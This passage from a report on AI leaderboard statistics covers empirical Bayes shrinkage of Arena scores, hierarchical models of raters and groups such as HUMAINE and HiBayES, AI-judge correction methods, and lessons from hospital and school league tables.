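If the observed scores have a standard deviation of 45 points and the average squared standard error is 425, t² is 2,025 − 425 = 1,600, and t is 40. If the subtraction gives a negative number, t² is set to zero and every model gets the group mean. In a large group, having to estimate t reduces accuracy only slightly. For 20 models whose true spread is twice the standard error, the expected error is only 2.5% higher than if the true spread were known, according to the formula that Dedieu and colleagues give.

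### A newcomer with 300 votes

Suppose the group mean is 1400 and t is 40. A new model scores 1480 after 300 votes, with a standard error of 20. Its w is 1,600/(1,600 + 400) = 0.8, so its new score is 0.8 × 1480 + 0.2 × 1400 = 1464. An incumbent with 20,000 votes and a score of 1470 has a w of 0.996, so its score barely changes. The new model goes from 10 points ahead of the incumbent to about 6 points behind.

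The new order is far from certain. After shrinkage, the newcomer's score still has a standard error of about 18 points, so there is a 38% chance that it is the better model. Based on the raw scores alone, that chance would have been 69%.

Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, describes shrinkage as adding imaginary games. If A beats B five times and there are no other results, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A an infinite lead, because those results are most probable if A always wins. Adding one imaginary win for each side changes the record from 5–0 to 6–1, which gives A a win rate of 86% and a lead of 311 points.

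For the newcomer, the group has the same weight as (347/40)² ≈ 75 imaginary votes against a 1400-point opponent, half of them wins. Then w = n/(n + 75), where n is the number of real votes.

| Real votes | w | Raw score | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.80 | 1480 | 1464 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 1480 | 1474 |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 1480 | 1478 |
| 20,000 | 0.996 | 1480 | 1480 |

If its raw score held at 1480, the newcomer would regain the lead after about 510 votes. Arena doesn't list a model until it has 1,000 votes, so shrinkage of this strength would rarely matter on its main leaderboard. For the top two models in mid-November, it would cut the leader's advantage from 4 points to about 2.5 without changing their order.

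For a typical model, adding the 75 imaginary votes improves accuracy as much as collecting 75 more real votes would. Either way, the expected squared error falls from s² to w × s², here from 400 to 320. Shrinkage therefore helps a panel of paid experts more than a website that receives thousands of votes a day.

### When the order changes

If two models have the same number of votes and the same group mean, they have the same w. Shrinkage multiplies the difference between their scores by w, so the model that was ahead stays ahead. Their order can change only if their standard errors or group means differ.

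In a Bradley-Terry fit, shrinkage also changes the opponents' scores. Glickman fitted the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season and chose the amount of shrinkage by testing predictions on games left out of the fit. The best amount was equivalent to adding 80 imaginary games to each team's 162 real ones. This lowered the top team's estimated chance of beating the bottom team from 80% to 71%.

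Before shrinkage, Toronto ranked just ahead of Philadelphia, by the equivalent of half an Arena point. After shrinkage, it ranked behind, although both teams had played 162 games. Philadelphia had won 96 games and Toronto 94, so Toronto's lead probably came from having faced stronger opponents. Shrinkage pulls the opponents' scores closer together, so teams get less credit for a hard schedule. On Arena, this could affect models that have faced unusually strong or weak opponents.

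### Correcting for the best of several versions

Shrinkage can also remove the selection bias that arises when a developer publishes the highest of several scores. If t is the spread among the developer's own versions, multiplying the top scorer's lead over the average version by w leaves, on average, only the part due to real quality. With 50 versions, 3,000 votes for each and a spread of 10 points, this reduces the top scorer's average lead from 26.6 points to 19.0, removing the 7.6 points due to luck.

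Pulling scores toward a group average fully corrects for picking the best of many versions only if the group consists of the versions the developer tested. Suppose 50 identical versions have a true score of 1480, and the best one scores 1494. Shrinking that score toward a leaderboard mean of 1400 with a spread of 40 lowers it only to 1492. This leaves 12 of the 14 points of inflation, because the formula uses the 40-point spread among leaderboard models, while these versions do not differ at all. Arena could make the full correction because it has the scores of the private versions, but outsiders can't.

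### What tests of shrinkage have found

Shrinkage is harder to apply to paired comparisons than to batting averages because one competitor's score depends on the others'. In *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018) developed a version that accounts for this. They rated teams on half of a season's games and predicted each team's win percentage in the other half. Shrinkage reduced the squared error by up to 16.8% in American football, where each team played 16 games, and up to 9.1% in basketball, where each played 82.

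Shrinkage changed the order of some football teams, but in basketball it did little except pull in one or two extreme teams. The gain also depended on how the researchers estimated the errors. One method, which resampled the real results, improved the football predictions by only 0.9%. Many pairs of teams had met only once, so every resample gave those pairs the same winner. The tests measured predictions and did not establish whether the new order was closer to the true one.

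A simulation is a clearer check because the true values are known. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), Corani, Benavoli and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) with known differences in accuracy on each dataset. Shrinking the measured differences toward their average reduced the mean squared error from 0.00036 to 0.00017 with five datasets and to 0.00012 with 50. More datasets helped because they gave better estimates of the mean and spread of the differences. The method reduced the error even though it assumed a bell curve and the true differences formed two clusters. However, it shrank results across datasets, which improves a comparison of two classifiers but doesn't directly rank many.

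The closest evidence on language models comes from tests with fixed answers. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues estimated how accurate four small models were on individual topics. They drew small samples of questions 1,000 times and compared the estimates with results on the full datasets. They shrank each result toward a prediction based on the topic, the model and the model's stated confidence, rather than toward a common mean. On multiple-choice questions, this lowered the mean squared error by 30% on average and made the 95% intervals 20% narrower.

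The gain was smaller when every topic had the same number of questions, at 19% with 10 questions per topic and 14% with 50. On one set of tasks that required written answers, the error rose by 60%, from 0.0010 to 0.0016. The raw averages there were already precise and the predictions were poor, so there was little to gain.

*Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies empirical Bayes to Arena votes, though not to the ranking. It estimates win rates for 298 pairs of models from 20% of the human votes and an AI judge's predictions. The judge was so biased that intervals based on its predictions alone missed the true rate 65% of the time, when they should have missed it 10% of the time. The researchers used the human votes to estimate the judge's bias for each pair, then shrank those estimates toward the typical bias. The resulting intervals were about 25% shorter than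 intervals from the votes alone and missed the true rate 11% of the time. A more flexible version shortened them by 29% but missed 15% of the time.

No one appears to have published a test of whether shrinkage brings Arena's ranking closer to the true order. Researchers could run one by taking models with at least 20,000 votes, keeping only 300 votes for some of them, and checking whether raw or shrunken scores better reproduced the original ranking. The gain from shrinkage would probably be small. If true scores are normally distributed with a spread of 40 points, and a random pair consists of one model whose score is known exactly and another whose score rests on 300 votes, raw scores order the pair correctly 89.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for shrunken scores.

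Arena's software may already shrink scores slightly. In a post on extensions of its rating method, LMArena included an optional penalty on large scores for use with small samples. *RSI Arena* (2026), which copies Arena's rating method, also mentions such a penalty in Arena's implementation. Someone has to choose the strength of a fixed penalty, whereas empirical Bayes estimates the strength from the data. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses empirical Bayes in a Bradley-Terry ranking of AI systems.

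### A breakthrough loses points at first

Shrinkage reduces the average error over a whole group, but it can increase the error for an unusual member. The statisticians Hastie and Efron warned of a "possible danger to individual estimates" (quoted in the blog post *Stein's paradox and batting averages*, 2018). Fogliato and colleagues advise against shrinkage for anyone who cares about only some members of the group.

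In the newcomer example, a model with a true score of 1520 would have an average shrunken score of 1496 after 300 votes. Its typical error would be 29 points with shrinkage and 20 without. The usual 95% interval around the shrunken score would contain the true score only 76% of the time. Raw scores are more accurate for any model whose true score is more than 60 points from the group mean, which is about 13% of models if true scores follow a normal distribution.

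The effect on rankings is easiest to see when there are many new models. Suppose 10,000 new models come from a group with a mean score of 1400 and a spread of 40, and each has 300 votes. About 400 of them are truly better than an incumbent with a score of 1470.

| | Raw scores | Shrunken scores |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers ranked above the incumbent | 588 | 252 |
| Truly better newcomers among them | 296 | 184 |
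| Truly better newcomers ranked below the incumbent | 104 | 217 |
| Total in the wrong place | 396 | 285 |

Half of the newcomers that lead on raw scores do so by luck. Shrinkage, which pulls uncertain scores toward the average, removes most of these and results in 28% fewer mistakes overall, but it misses twice as many real improvements. A company choosing a model for years of use might accept that tradeoff, while someone looking for the next important model might not.

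Pulling scores toward the average penalizes a breakthrough model less as it collects more votes. The model with a true score of 1520 would lose 24 points on average at 300 votes, 8 at 1,000 and 3 at 3,000. A clear outlier also moves less if the statistician assumes a distribution that allows for a few extreme values, as Corani and colleagues did.

Another solution is to collect more votes that compare the two models directly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) simulated how well a lab could estimate a new version's win rate against its predecessor. With 300 decisive votes, the typical error was 2.8 percentage points if the votes compared the two versions directly and 3.9 if they came from battles with unrelated models. With 3,000 votes, the errors were 0.9 and 2.7. The indirect estimate improved much less because direct battles between related models are more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry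 formula predicts. Neither more indirect votes nor shrinkage corrects that error.

### Which average?

The newcomer fell behind the incumbent because the calculation used a mean of 1400 for both. But AI models improve quickly, so a new model is probably better than the leaderboard average. If recent models average 1450, the newcomer's shrunken score is 0.8 × 1480 + 0.2 × 1450 = 1474, and it keeps its lead, as it would with any mean above about 1429. The ranking therefore depends on which models are averaged, and including many old ones favors incumbents.

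The standard formula assumes that a model's number of votes is unrelated to its quality. New models violate this assumption because they have few votes and high scores. Sampling rules can violate it in the other direction. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) simulates a variant of Arena's 2025 policy that chooses 10% of pairs at random. For the other 90%, the policy gives a pair from the top 30% of models nine times the weight of a pair from the rest. Strong models then collect more votes, so their scores shrink less. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) addresses this by letting the mean and the spread depend on the standard error.

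Pulling scores toward the average of a more specific group can improve predictions. In data on baseball at-bats, Ragain and colleagues pulled pitchers' scores toward the average for pitchers and batters' scores toward the average for batters. A leaderboard could similarly use each developer's past record, but then two models with identical votes would get different scores. Suppose two models both score 1480 after 300 votes, one from a company whose earlier models averaged 1460 and the other from a company whose earlier models averaged 1380. Their adjusted scores would be 1476 and 1460.

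Those may be the best available predictions, since good developers tend to release good models. But using them as contest results would be unfair to the second company, which would start 16 points behind because of its old models. A site could avoid this by grouping models by release date instead of developer. It could also publish the score from votes alone next to the shrunken one, with the group mean and the spread, so readers could see how much the adjustment changed the order.

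### Scores and ranks

Even with the right group, sorting by the best estimate of each score doesn't necessarily give the best estimate of each rank. Suppose three incumbents have scores of 1470, 1469 and 1468, all known almost exactly, and the newcomer has a shrunken score of 1464 with a standard error of 18. The newcomer's true score is probably either above all three or below all three.

| Model | Score | Average rank | Chance of being best |
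|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent A | 1470 | 1.4 | 63% |
| Incumbent B | 1469 | 2.4 | 0% |
| Incumbent C | 1468 | 3.4 | 0% |
| Newcomer | 1464 | 2.8 | 37% |

The newcomer is fourth by score, third by average rank and second by its chance of being best. Someone who has to pick one model now should choose by score, because A is expected to perform best. But someone choosing two models for a larger test should include the newcomer, since B and C have no chance of beating A.

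Shrunken scores also lie closer together than the true scores. With 300 votes per model and a true spread of 40 points, the shrunken scores would have a spread of about 36. The top model's lead would look too small on average, and a count of models above a fixed threshold such as 1480 would be too low. Estimating ranks or counts correctly requires using the full range of plausible scores for each model.

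Fogliato and colleagues point out that their 95% intervals cover the true values 95% of the time on average over the group, whereas an ordinary interval is meant to do so for each member of the group. A reader who uses one of their intervals to test whether one particular model is better than another could therefore draw an unsupported conclusion.

### Pulling a dangerous model toward a safe average

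Suppose a developer's earlier models gave unsafe responses to 1% of test prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Shrinkage counts this history as about 98 extra tests of the new model, one of them a failure. If the new model fails 8 of 100 actual tests, its estimated failure rate falls from 8% to 9/198, or 4.5%. With a limit of 5%, shrinkage would change the developer's decision from blocking the release to allowing it.

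The mistake here is to compare a single best estimate with the limit. Squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, but releasing a dangerous model usually does more harm than delaying a safe one. The same calculation still gives roughly a one-in-three chance that the new model's true failure rate is above 5%. If a wrong release is ten times as harmful as a wrong delay, the developer should delay whenever that chance is above 1 in 11. Shrinkage and the raw result would then both lead to a delay.

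A harder problem is that the new model may not belong with the old ones. A more capable model can fail in ways its predecessors could not, and that is when the tests matter most. If it passed all 100 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate from those results alone would be 3%. Adding the earlier models' record would lower the limit to about 1.5%, but only by assuming that the new model resembles them.

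Shrinkage can still be useful when it raises a model's estimated risk. After 100 tests without a failure, the raw estimate of the failure rate is zero, which is almost certainly too low, and shrinking it toward the earlier models' record raises it to 0.5%. A developer could let other models' results raise a new model's estimated risk but never lower it.

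## Do hierarchical models of raters, prompts and groups help?

Hierarchical models help most when a few raters cast most of the votes, or when the panel differs from the people who will use the AI models. They give more realistic margins of error and can show which groups prefer which AI model. There is much less evidence that they produce a better ranking.

### More than one score per AI model

A Bradley-Terry fit explains every vote by two scores and chance. A hierarchical model adds terms for the rater, the prompt or the rater's group:

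log odds that A beats B = (a − b) + rater's lean toward A + prompt's lean toward A.

A lean is the amount by which one rater or prompt departs from the average. A hierarchical model estimates each rater's lean partly from that rater's votes and partly from everyone else's. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it is the same calculation that shrinks AI models' scores, applied to raters.

Suppose ten people compare A and B. One casts 1,000 votes and the other nine cast 20 each. How often they prefer A varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

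| Method | Weight of the busiest rater | Actual standard error of A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every vote equally | 85% | 8.6 points |
| Average the ten raters' own win rates | 10% | 4.6 points |
| Hierarchical model | 20% | 4.5 points |

The formula for independent votes would put the first standard error at 1.5 points, when it is actually 8.6. The hierarchical model corrects both the weights and the margin of error, but averaging the raters' win rates does almost as well. If all ten raters had cast the same number of votes, the three methods would give nearly the same win rate, and only the margin of error from the independent-votes formula would be wrong.

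Google used hierarchical regressions in *LearnLM* (2024), a report on adapting its Gemini models for teaching, because each expert had assessed each system several times. Treating those assessments as independent would have overstated the researchers' certainty.

### HUMAINE: adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics

The largest published example for AI models is HUMAINE, a leaderboard that adjusts for voters' backgrounds. For this leaderboard, 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 AI models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked a winner or a tie on each of five questions. One asked for the overall winner, and the other four covered reasoning, communication style, how smoothly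 the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety.

HUMAINE balanced recruitment across 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. It collected 119,890 judgments, or about 24,000 comparisons if everyone answered all five questions. That is roughly one comparison per person, too few for a statistical model to separate individual preferences from chance, so HUMAINE estimates effects for groups but not for individual raters or prompts.

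For each comparison, the fit calculates A's advantage with a particular rater:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3.

Here θ is an AI model's baseline skill, and u is the sum of its three adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together about as large as one alone. The chances of the three outcomes are then

P(A wins) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η)/Z,

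where Z is the sum of the three numerators, so that the chances add up to 1. The constant ν sets how common ties are, and each of the five questions has its own.

Suppose A's baseline skill is 0.05 higher than B's, and ν is 0.222, which gives 10% ties between equal models. For an average rater, A wins 47% of the time and B wins 43%. Now suppose raters over 55 have an adjustment of −0.1 for A and +0.1 for B. For them, η is 0.05 − 0.2/√3, or about −0.065, so A wins 42% of the time and B wins 48%. These small adjustments are enough to make raters over 55 favor B when the average rater favors A.

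Partial pooling matters because each of the 22 groups supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per AI model on average. A score from one group's votes alone would have a standard error of 25 to 30 Arena points. HUMAINE instead starts from the overall score and moves a group's score away from it only as far as that group's votes justify.

### What HUMAINE found

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The researchers drew many sets of scores that were plausible given the votes and their assumptions, and this is the share of sets in which Gemini led. The figure doesn't account for wrong assumptions or an unrepresentative panel. A DeepSeek model was second, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

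Participants' preferences differed most by age. An AI model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

Some of these shifts are due to chance, since small errors can move a model several places when many scores are close. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected all three kinds of grouping about equally. The extra movement between age groups is therefore probably real.

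On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. A tester would therefore need about 2.6 times as many comparisons to get as many decisive votes on safety as on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom give people anything to judge safety by. About 13% of the conversations were about health or medicine and 9% were about sports, and few people would discover a dangerous failure while discussing either. Collecting conversations about sensitive topics would help more than improving the statistical model.

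The paper's results section ranks Gemini first on all five questions, but its discussion ranks the DeepSeek model first on one of them, communication style.

All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid study participants and benefits if developers believe they need representative panels. The age differences could still be real, and the researchers released their data for others to check. But the paper doesn't compare its ranking with one from a plain Bradley-Terry fit to the same votes, so it doesn't show that the plain fit would have ranked the models worse. A plain fit would also have benefited from the balanced recruitment, which may have improved the ranking more than the group adjustments did. Anyone with the data could fit both the plain and the hierarchical model to most of the votes and see which better predicts the rest.

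### Reweighting a panel to match the population

After estimating the group adjustments, HUMAINE weights them by each group's share in census data. This is post-stratification, which opinion pollsters use when their respondents don't match the electorate. In this example, 1,000 people compare A and B:

| Age | Prefer A | Share of the sample | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
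| 35–54 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 55 and over | 40% | 10% | 40% |

In the sample, 55% of people prefer A. Weighting the three rates by the population shares instead gives

0.3 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 49%,

so B is now slightly ahead.

The correction gives the 100 oldest respondents 40% of the weight and raises the standard error from 1.6 to 2.2 points. The 1,000 votes then provide about as much precision as 500 from a representative sample. Balanced recruitment keeps the loss of precision small because no group has only a handful of people.

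HUMAINE also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add together. If older Black raters' preferences differ from the sum of the adjustments for age and ethnicity, the model misses the difference. Combinations of traits did matter in some of the safety ratings discussed earlier. Adding a term for every combination would remove the assumption, but each combination would have very few votes, so the fit would pull most of those terms close to zero.

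Post-stratification also relies on the people sampled from each group being typical of it. A 70-year-old who completes paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than most people of that age. Giving this person more weight does not correct the difference.

### Families of AI models

The groups in a statistical model can also be groups of AI models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* tested whether Bradley-Terry scores correctly predict votes between close relatives, such as two versions of one model. The researchers used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

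log odds that A beats B = k × (a − b).

For unrelated models, k is 1. A higher k means that votes are more one-sided than the scores imply.

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. Their results against other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

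This is probably because near-copies respond in mostly the same way, so voters judge them on the few things that differ. When voters compare two unrelated models, differences in style can decide the vote either way, which brings the result closer to even. In a later Arena dataset, similar wording alone predicted the effect so well that adding labels for model families barely improved the prediction.

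A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into about 57%. By the formula for an 80% chance of detection, a developer would then need about 420 direct votes, instead of 780, to show that a new version beats the old one.

The size of the effect depends partly on how the analyst treats ties. The multiplier for two versions of one model falls to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win. In the later dataset, which has far fewer votes, the multiplier was 1.24, but its interval was too wide to confirm the effect for versions alone.

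The researchers then added six parameters, one for decisiveness and one for ties in each kind of relationship, and tested the predictions on votes they had held back. On average, the predicted log odds between related AI models had been about 9% too close to even, and the decisiveness terms reduced this to about 4%. Overall prediction error fell by only about 0.1%, mostly because the new statistical model handled ties better. Rival statistical models that used hundreds of extra parameters to find patterns in the votes alone improved less, and they did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of AI models they had not seen.

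The leaderboard order hardly changed. The largest score change was 8 points, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so relatedness between models had little influence on the scores. When the researchers applied the correction to newer models without refitting it, they could not show that it still improved the predicted win rates.

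### Two government toolkits

Government institutes have promoted hierarchical models for tests with fixed answers, which have questions instead of prompts and no raters. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that estimates an AI model's ability on individual tests, on subject areas and overall. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall ability lies midway between the estimates for the two areas.

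The midpoint is more sensible if coding and reasoning matter equally, but weighting them equally is a decision about what to measure. Averaging the two percentages would give much the same answer. The hierarchical model's overall interval is also much wider, because two subject areas give little information about how the AI model would do in a third.

In a second example, Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, usually with ten attempts per task. The dataset has 11,650 results, but a model usually passed all its attempts at a task or failed them all, so ten attempts gave little more information than one. The researchers let each task have its own success rate so that repeated attempts at it didn't count as separate tasks.

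Their rule for declaring two AI models equal is less convincing. They treat performance as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With few data, the intervals are wide, so one can contain the other even when the models differ a lot. A safer method is to decide in advance what range of differences would be negligible, then check whether the interval for the difference lies within it.

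The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a similar proposal. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second estimate is less certain because the test includes only some of the possible questions. Two AI models may therefore differ clearly on a test without good evidence that they differ on other questions of that kind.

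*New Report*, NIST's summary of this work, describes results for 22 AI models on three tests. The hierarchical method gave narrower intervals than simpler methods for accuracy on all questions similar to those in the tests, while the estimates stayed about the same. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty varies between questions, which an analyst can partly check against the data.

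The method also shows where the uncertainty comes from. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a test of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", a test of judging whether arguments are valid. On the penguin test, the models tended to get the same question right or wrong every time, but did much better on some questions than on others. On the fallacies test, results varied more between attempts at the same question, so repeating questions adds more information there. Likewise, whether a human panel needs more prompts or more ratings of each prompt depends on how much of the error comes from each source.

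### Sharpening a few human votes with many automated ones

AI judges are cheap but biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human votes to estimate an AI judge's bias, then corrects a much larger set of its verdicts. The simplest version is

estimate = judge's average on many prompts + average of (human vote − judge's verdict) on a few prompts.

Suppose people compare A and B on 200 prompts and prefer A 56% of the time. The judge picks A on 63% of the same prompts, so it overstates A's win rate by 7 points. On another 10,000 prompts the judge picks A 60% of the time, and the corrected estimate is 60% − 7% = 53%. This is lower than 56% because the large set shows that A did unusually well on the 200 prompts.

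The benefit depends on how well the automated judge predicts individual human votes. If its predictions have a correlation r with those votes, an unlimited number of optimally weighted automated verdicts reduces the squared standard error by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.6 reduces it by 36%, the same as collecting 56% more human votes. A judge that gets the average right but can't predict on which prompts people prefer A doesn't reduce the error.

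*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to rank spreads, using Arena votes and three AI judges. Its spreads covered the human-preferred ranking more often than spreads based on the AI judges alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extended the approach to platforms that choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes. In a test with ten AI models, 10,000 human-style votes and 30,000 extra prompts, the method narrowed the score intervals by 19%. In 74% of trials, it correctly established which model was best, compared with 52% for the votes alone.

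The "human" votes in that test came from another AI system that predicts preferences, so the gain with real voters could be smaller. But Ling and colleagues' related method shortened intervals by a similar amount with real Arena votes, so a gain of this size is realistic. The savings also depend on how informative the judge is. In a separate simulation, a perfect judge let a platform spend 53% less on running AI models for the same precision, while a useless judge saved almost nothing. When models were ranked by the judge's verdicts alone, the 90% intervals for at least one pair of models almost never contained the true difference.

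The way a platform picks pairs can also distort the result. When strong models are compared with each other more often, those pairs have more influence on the Bradley-Terry fit, which matters if no single score per model describes the votes exactly. In the same study, under a sampling policy resembling Arena's, 90% intervals from human votes covered the true difference only 72% of the time for the worst-covered pair. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's selection probability raised this to 88%.

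Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, drop the Bradley-Terry assumption. One of their scores is an AI model's average chance of beating the others. This score still has a clear meaning if voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of Bradley-Terry strengths can reproduce. Their method can also use AI judges, with a correction from human votes.

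### Ranking a new model before anyone has voted on it

A developer may want to know how people would rank a model that only AI judges have evaluated. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from older models that have votes from both people and AI judges. For each judge, the researchers estimate how strongly its verdicts follow human scores and which features of a response, such as length, bias it. They then use these estimates to correct the judge's verdicts on the new model.

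They tested the method on 20 models from Arena, treating each in turn as new and hiding its human votes. The predicted rank was off by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method. But the 95% intervals contained the score from human votes for only 14 of the 20 models, although about 19 were expected. Part of the shortfall may come from errors in those human scores, which the intervals did not account for.

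More automated votes can't solve this problem completely. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues kept 1,000 human votes and raised the number of AI verdicts from 1,000 to 16,000. This sharply reduced the error due to the AI judges but hardly changed the error due to the human votes. The method also assumes that each judge treats the new model as it treated the old ones. If the new model has an unmeasured habit that appeals to AI judges but not to people, only human votes on that model would reveal it.

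### Few raters leave room for assumptions

A hierarchical model has to estimate how much raters differ, and a small panel says little about that. Suppose the raters' rates of preferring A have a measured standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even if each person had cast so many votes that their own rate was exact, the spread in the wider population would remain uncertain:

| Raters | 95% interval for the true standard deviation (points) |
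|---|---|
| 5 | 6 to 29 |
| 10 | 7 to 18 |
| 20 | 8 to 15 |
| 100 | 9 to 12 |

With five raters, the usual formula gives A's win rate a margin of ±8.8 points. Allowing for the uncertain spread widens it to ±12.4.

Bayesian versions of these models, including HUMAINE and HiBayES, also need a prior, an assumption about plausible values made before seeing the data. The prior hardly matters when there are many raters or questions, but it can decide the result when there are few. In the example with coding and reasoning, the prior in HiBayES favored very small differences between subject areas, but thousands of answers easily outweighed it. If the AI model had instead answered 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions correctly, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates to within about 2 percentage points of each other. Someone reading only the output could conclude that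 the AI model was equally good at both.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have some freedom in choosing a prior, but reply that others can criticize a prior that is stated. They recommend checking what the prior implies before fitting the data. Repeating the analysis with a wider prior would also help. If the preferred AI model changes, there are too few data to decide between the models.

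*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) weighs the same tradeoff in presenting a tool for small AI evaluations. It describes Bayesian methods as attractive for small samples, partly because people already tend to read ordinary confidence intervals as statements of probability, but the tool uses methods that don't need a prior.

HUMAINE is less exposed to this problem than a five-person panel. It has only a few age groups, but it pools the adjustments of all 28 AI models to estimate how much age matters.

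The usual assumption that raters' leanings follow a bell curve can also fail, as it would for the linguists who split into two camps over GPT-4o's Kanuri sentences. A hierarchical model would correctly show that the linguists differed greatly, but its estimate would still fall between the two camps.

### People who were never asked

Post-stratification can give more weight to a group with few members in the sample, but not to a group with none. HUMAINE covers only the United States and the United Kingdom, which were chosen partly because of budget and partly because suitable census data were available. It doesn't adjust for gender, education or income.

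A hierarchical model can still produce an estimate for people outside the sample. For voters in India, HUMAINE's method would return the average for the countries it covers, with a wider margin. That margin would be based on the assumption that Indian voters differ from the average about as much as the American and British groups differ from one another, which nobody could check without votes from India.

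## What do other fields require of rankings, and would it help here?

Schools, hospitals, chess organizers, pollsters and makers of medical devices had to deal with small samples long before AI leaderboards existed. Most of the rules they adopted would show readers how uncertain an AI ranking is, and several would take almost no extra work. The rules do much less about bias, as election polls show.

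### League tables of surgeons, schools and clinics

In December 1990, the *New York Times* ranked hospitals in New York State by deaths after heart bypass surgery, and figures for named surgeons came out the following year. In one year, 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other. If the order had been random, about 50% would have moved.

In Britain, such a list is called a league table. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) used death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients had been, to calculate how precisely 17 New York surgeons could be ranked. Each surgeon had done between 222 and 762 operations and lost between 5 and 33 patients. With so few deaths, only five of the 17 clearly belonged in the upper or lower half. About two-thirds of pairs of schools were also too close to tell apart, even after adjustment for students' earlier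 exam results.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that a ranking can be used to pick out a few extreme cases for closer study, but not to judge each institution. They wanted an uncertainty interval around every estimate or rank, and a warning on every official table.

Marshall and Spiegelhalter gave a simple method for calculating rank intervals in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (1998). A computer draws a plausible success rate for each clinic from a bell curve around its measured rate, then ranks the clinics by these draws. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of a clinic's ranks form its interval.

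Success rates at the 52 British clinics in the study ranged from 4.9% to 23.7% per treatment, but only one clinic clearly belonged in the bottom quarter. The clinic ranked sixth from the top had done just 82 treatments and could have belonged in the lower half. Another fell 22 places in a year, although its success rate had not changed significantly. In the previous year's figures, the lowest-ranked clinic had no births from 22 treatments, which would happen to an average clinic about 3% of the time.

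The same method would improve on Arena's rank spread. For the top three models in mid-November, it gives the leader a 76% chance of being first, the second model 24% and the third less than 1%. The 95% interval for the leader's rank is first to second, whereas Arena's spread is first to third. The calculation treats the errors as independent and uses only the scores and margins that Arena already publishes.

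Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also used a narrower interval for readers who want to compare two particular schools. They chose its width so that two intervals just touch when the difference reaches the 5% significance level. If the standard errors are equal, the interval extends 1.39 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. On Arena, a margin of ±5 would become ±3.5, and the overlap rule would then be no stricter than an ordinary test. Someone who searched the whole table for differences would still find false ones.

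It is unclear whether intervals and warnings changed how people use league tables. *School League Tables* (Goldstein and Leckie, 2008) argued that the tables did not tell parents what they needed to know and that publication should stop. *Measuring success* (Foley and Goldstein, 2012) found little good evidence about league tables and recommended prominent warnings, 16 years after Goldstein and Spiegelhalter asked for them.

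### When adjusted tables make small hospitals look average

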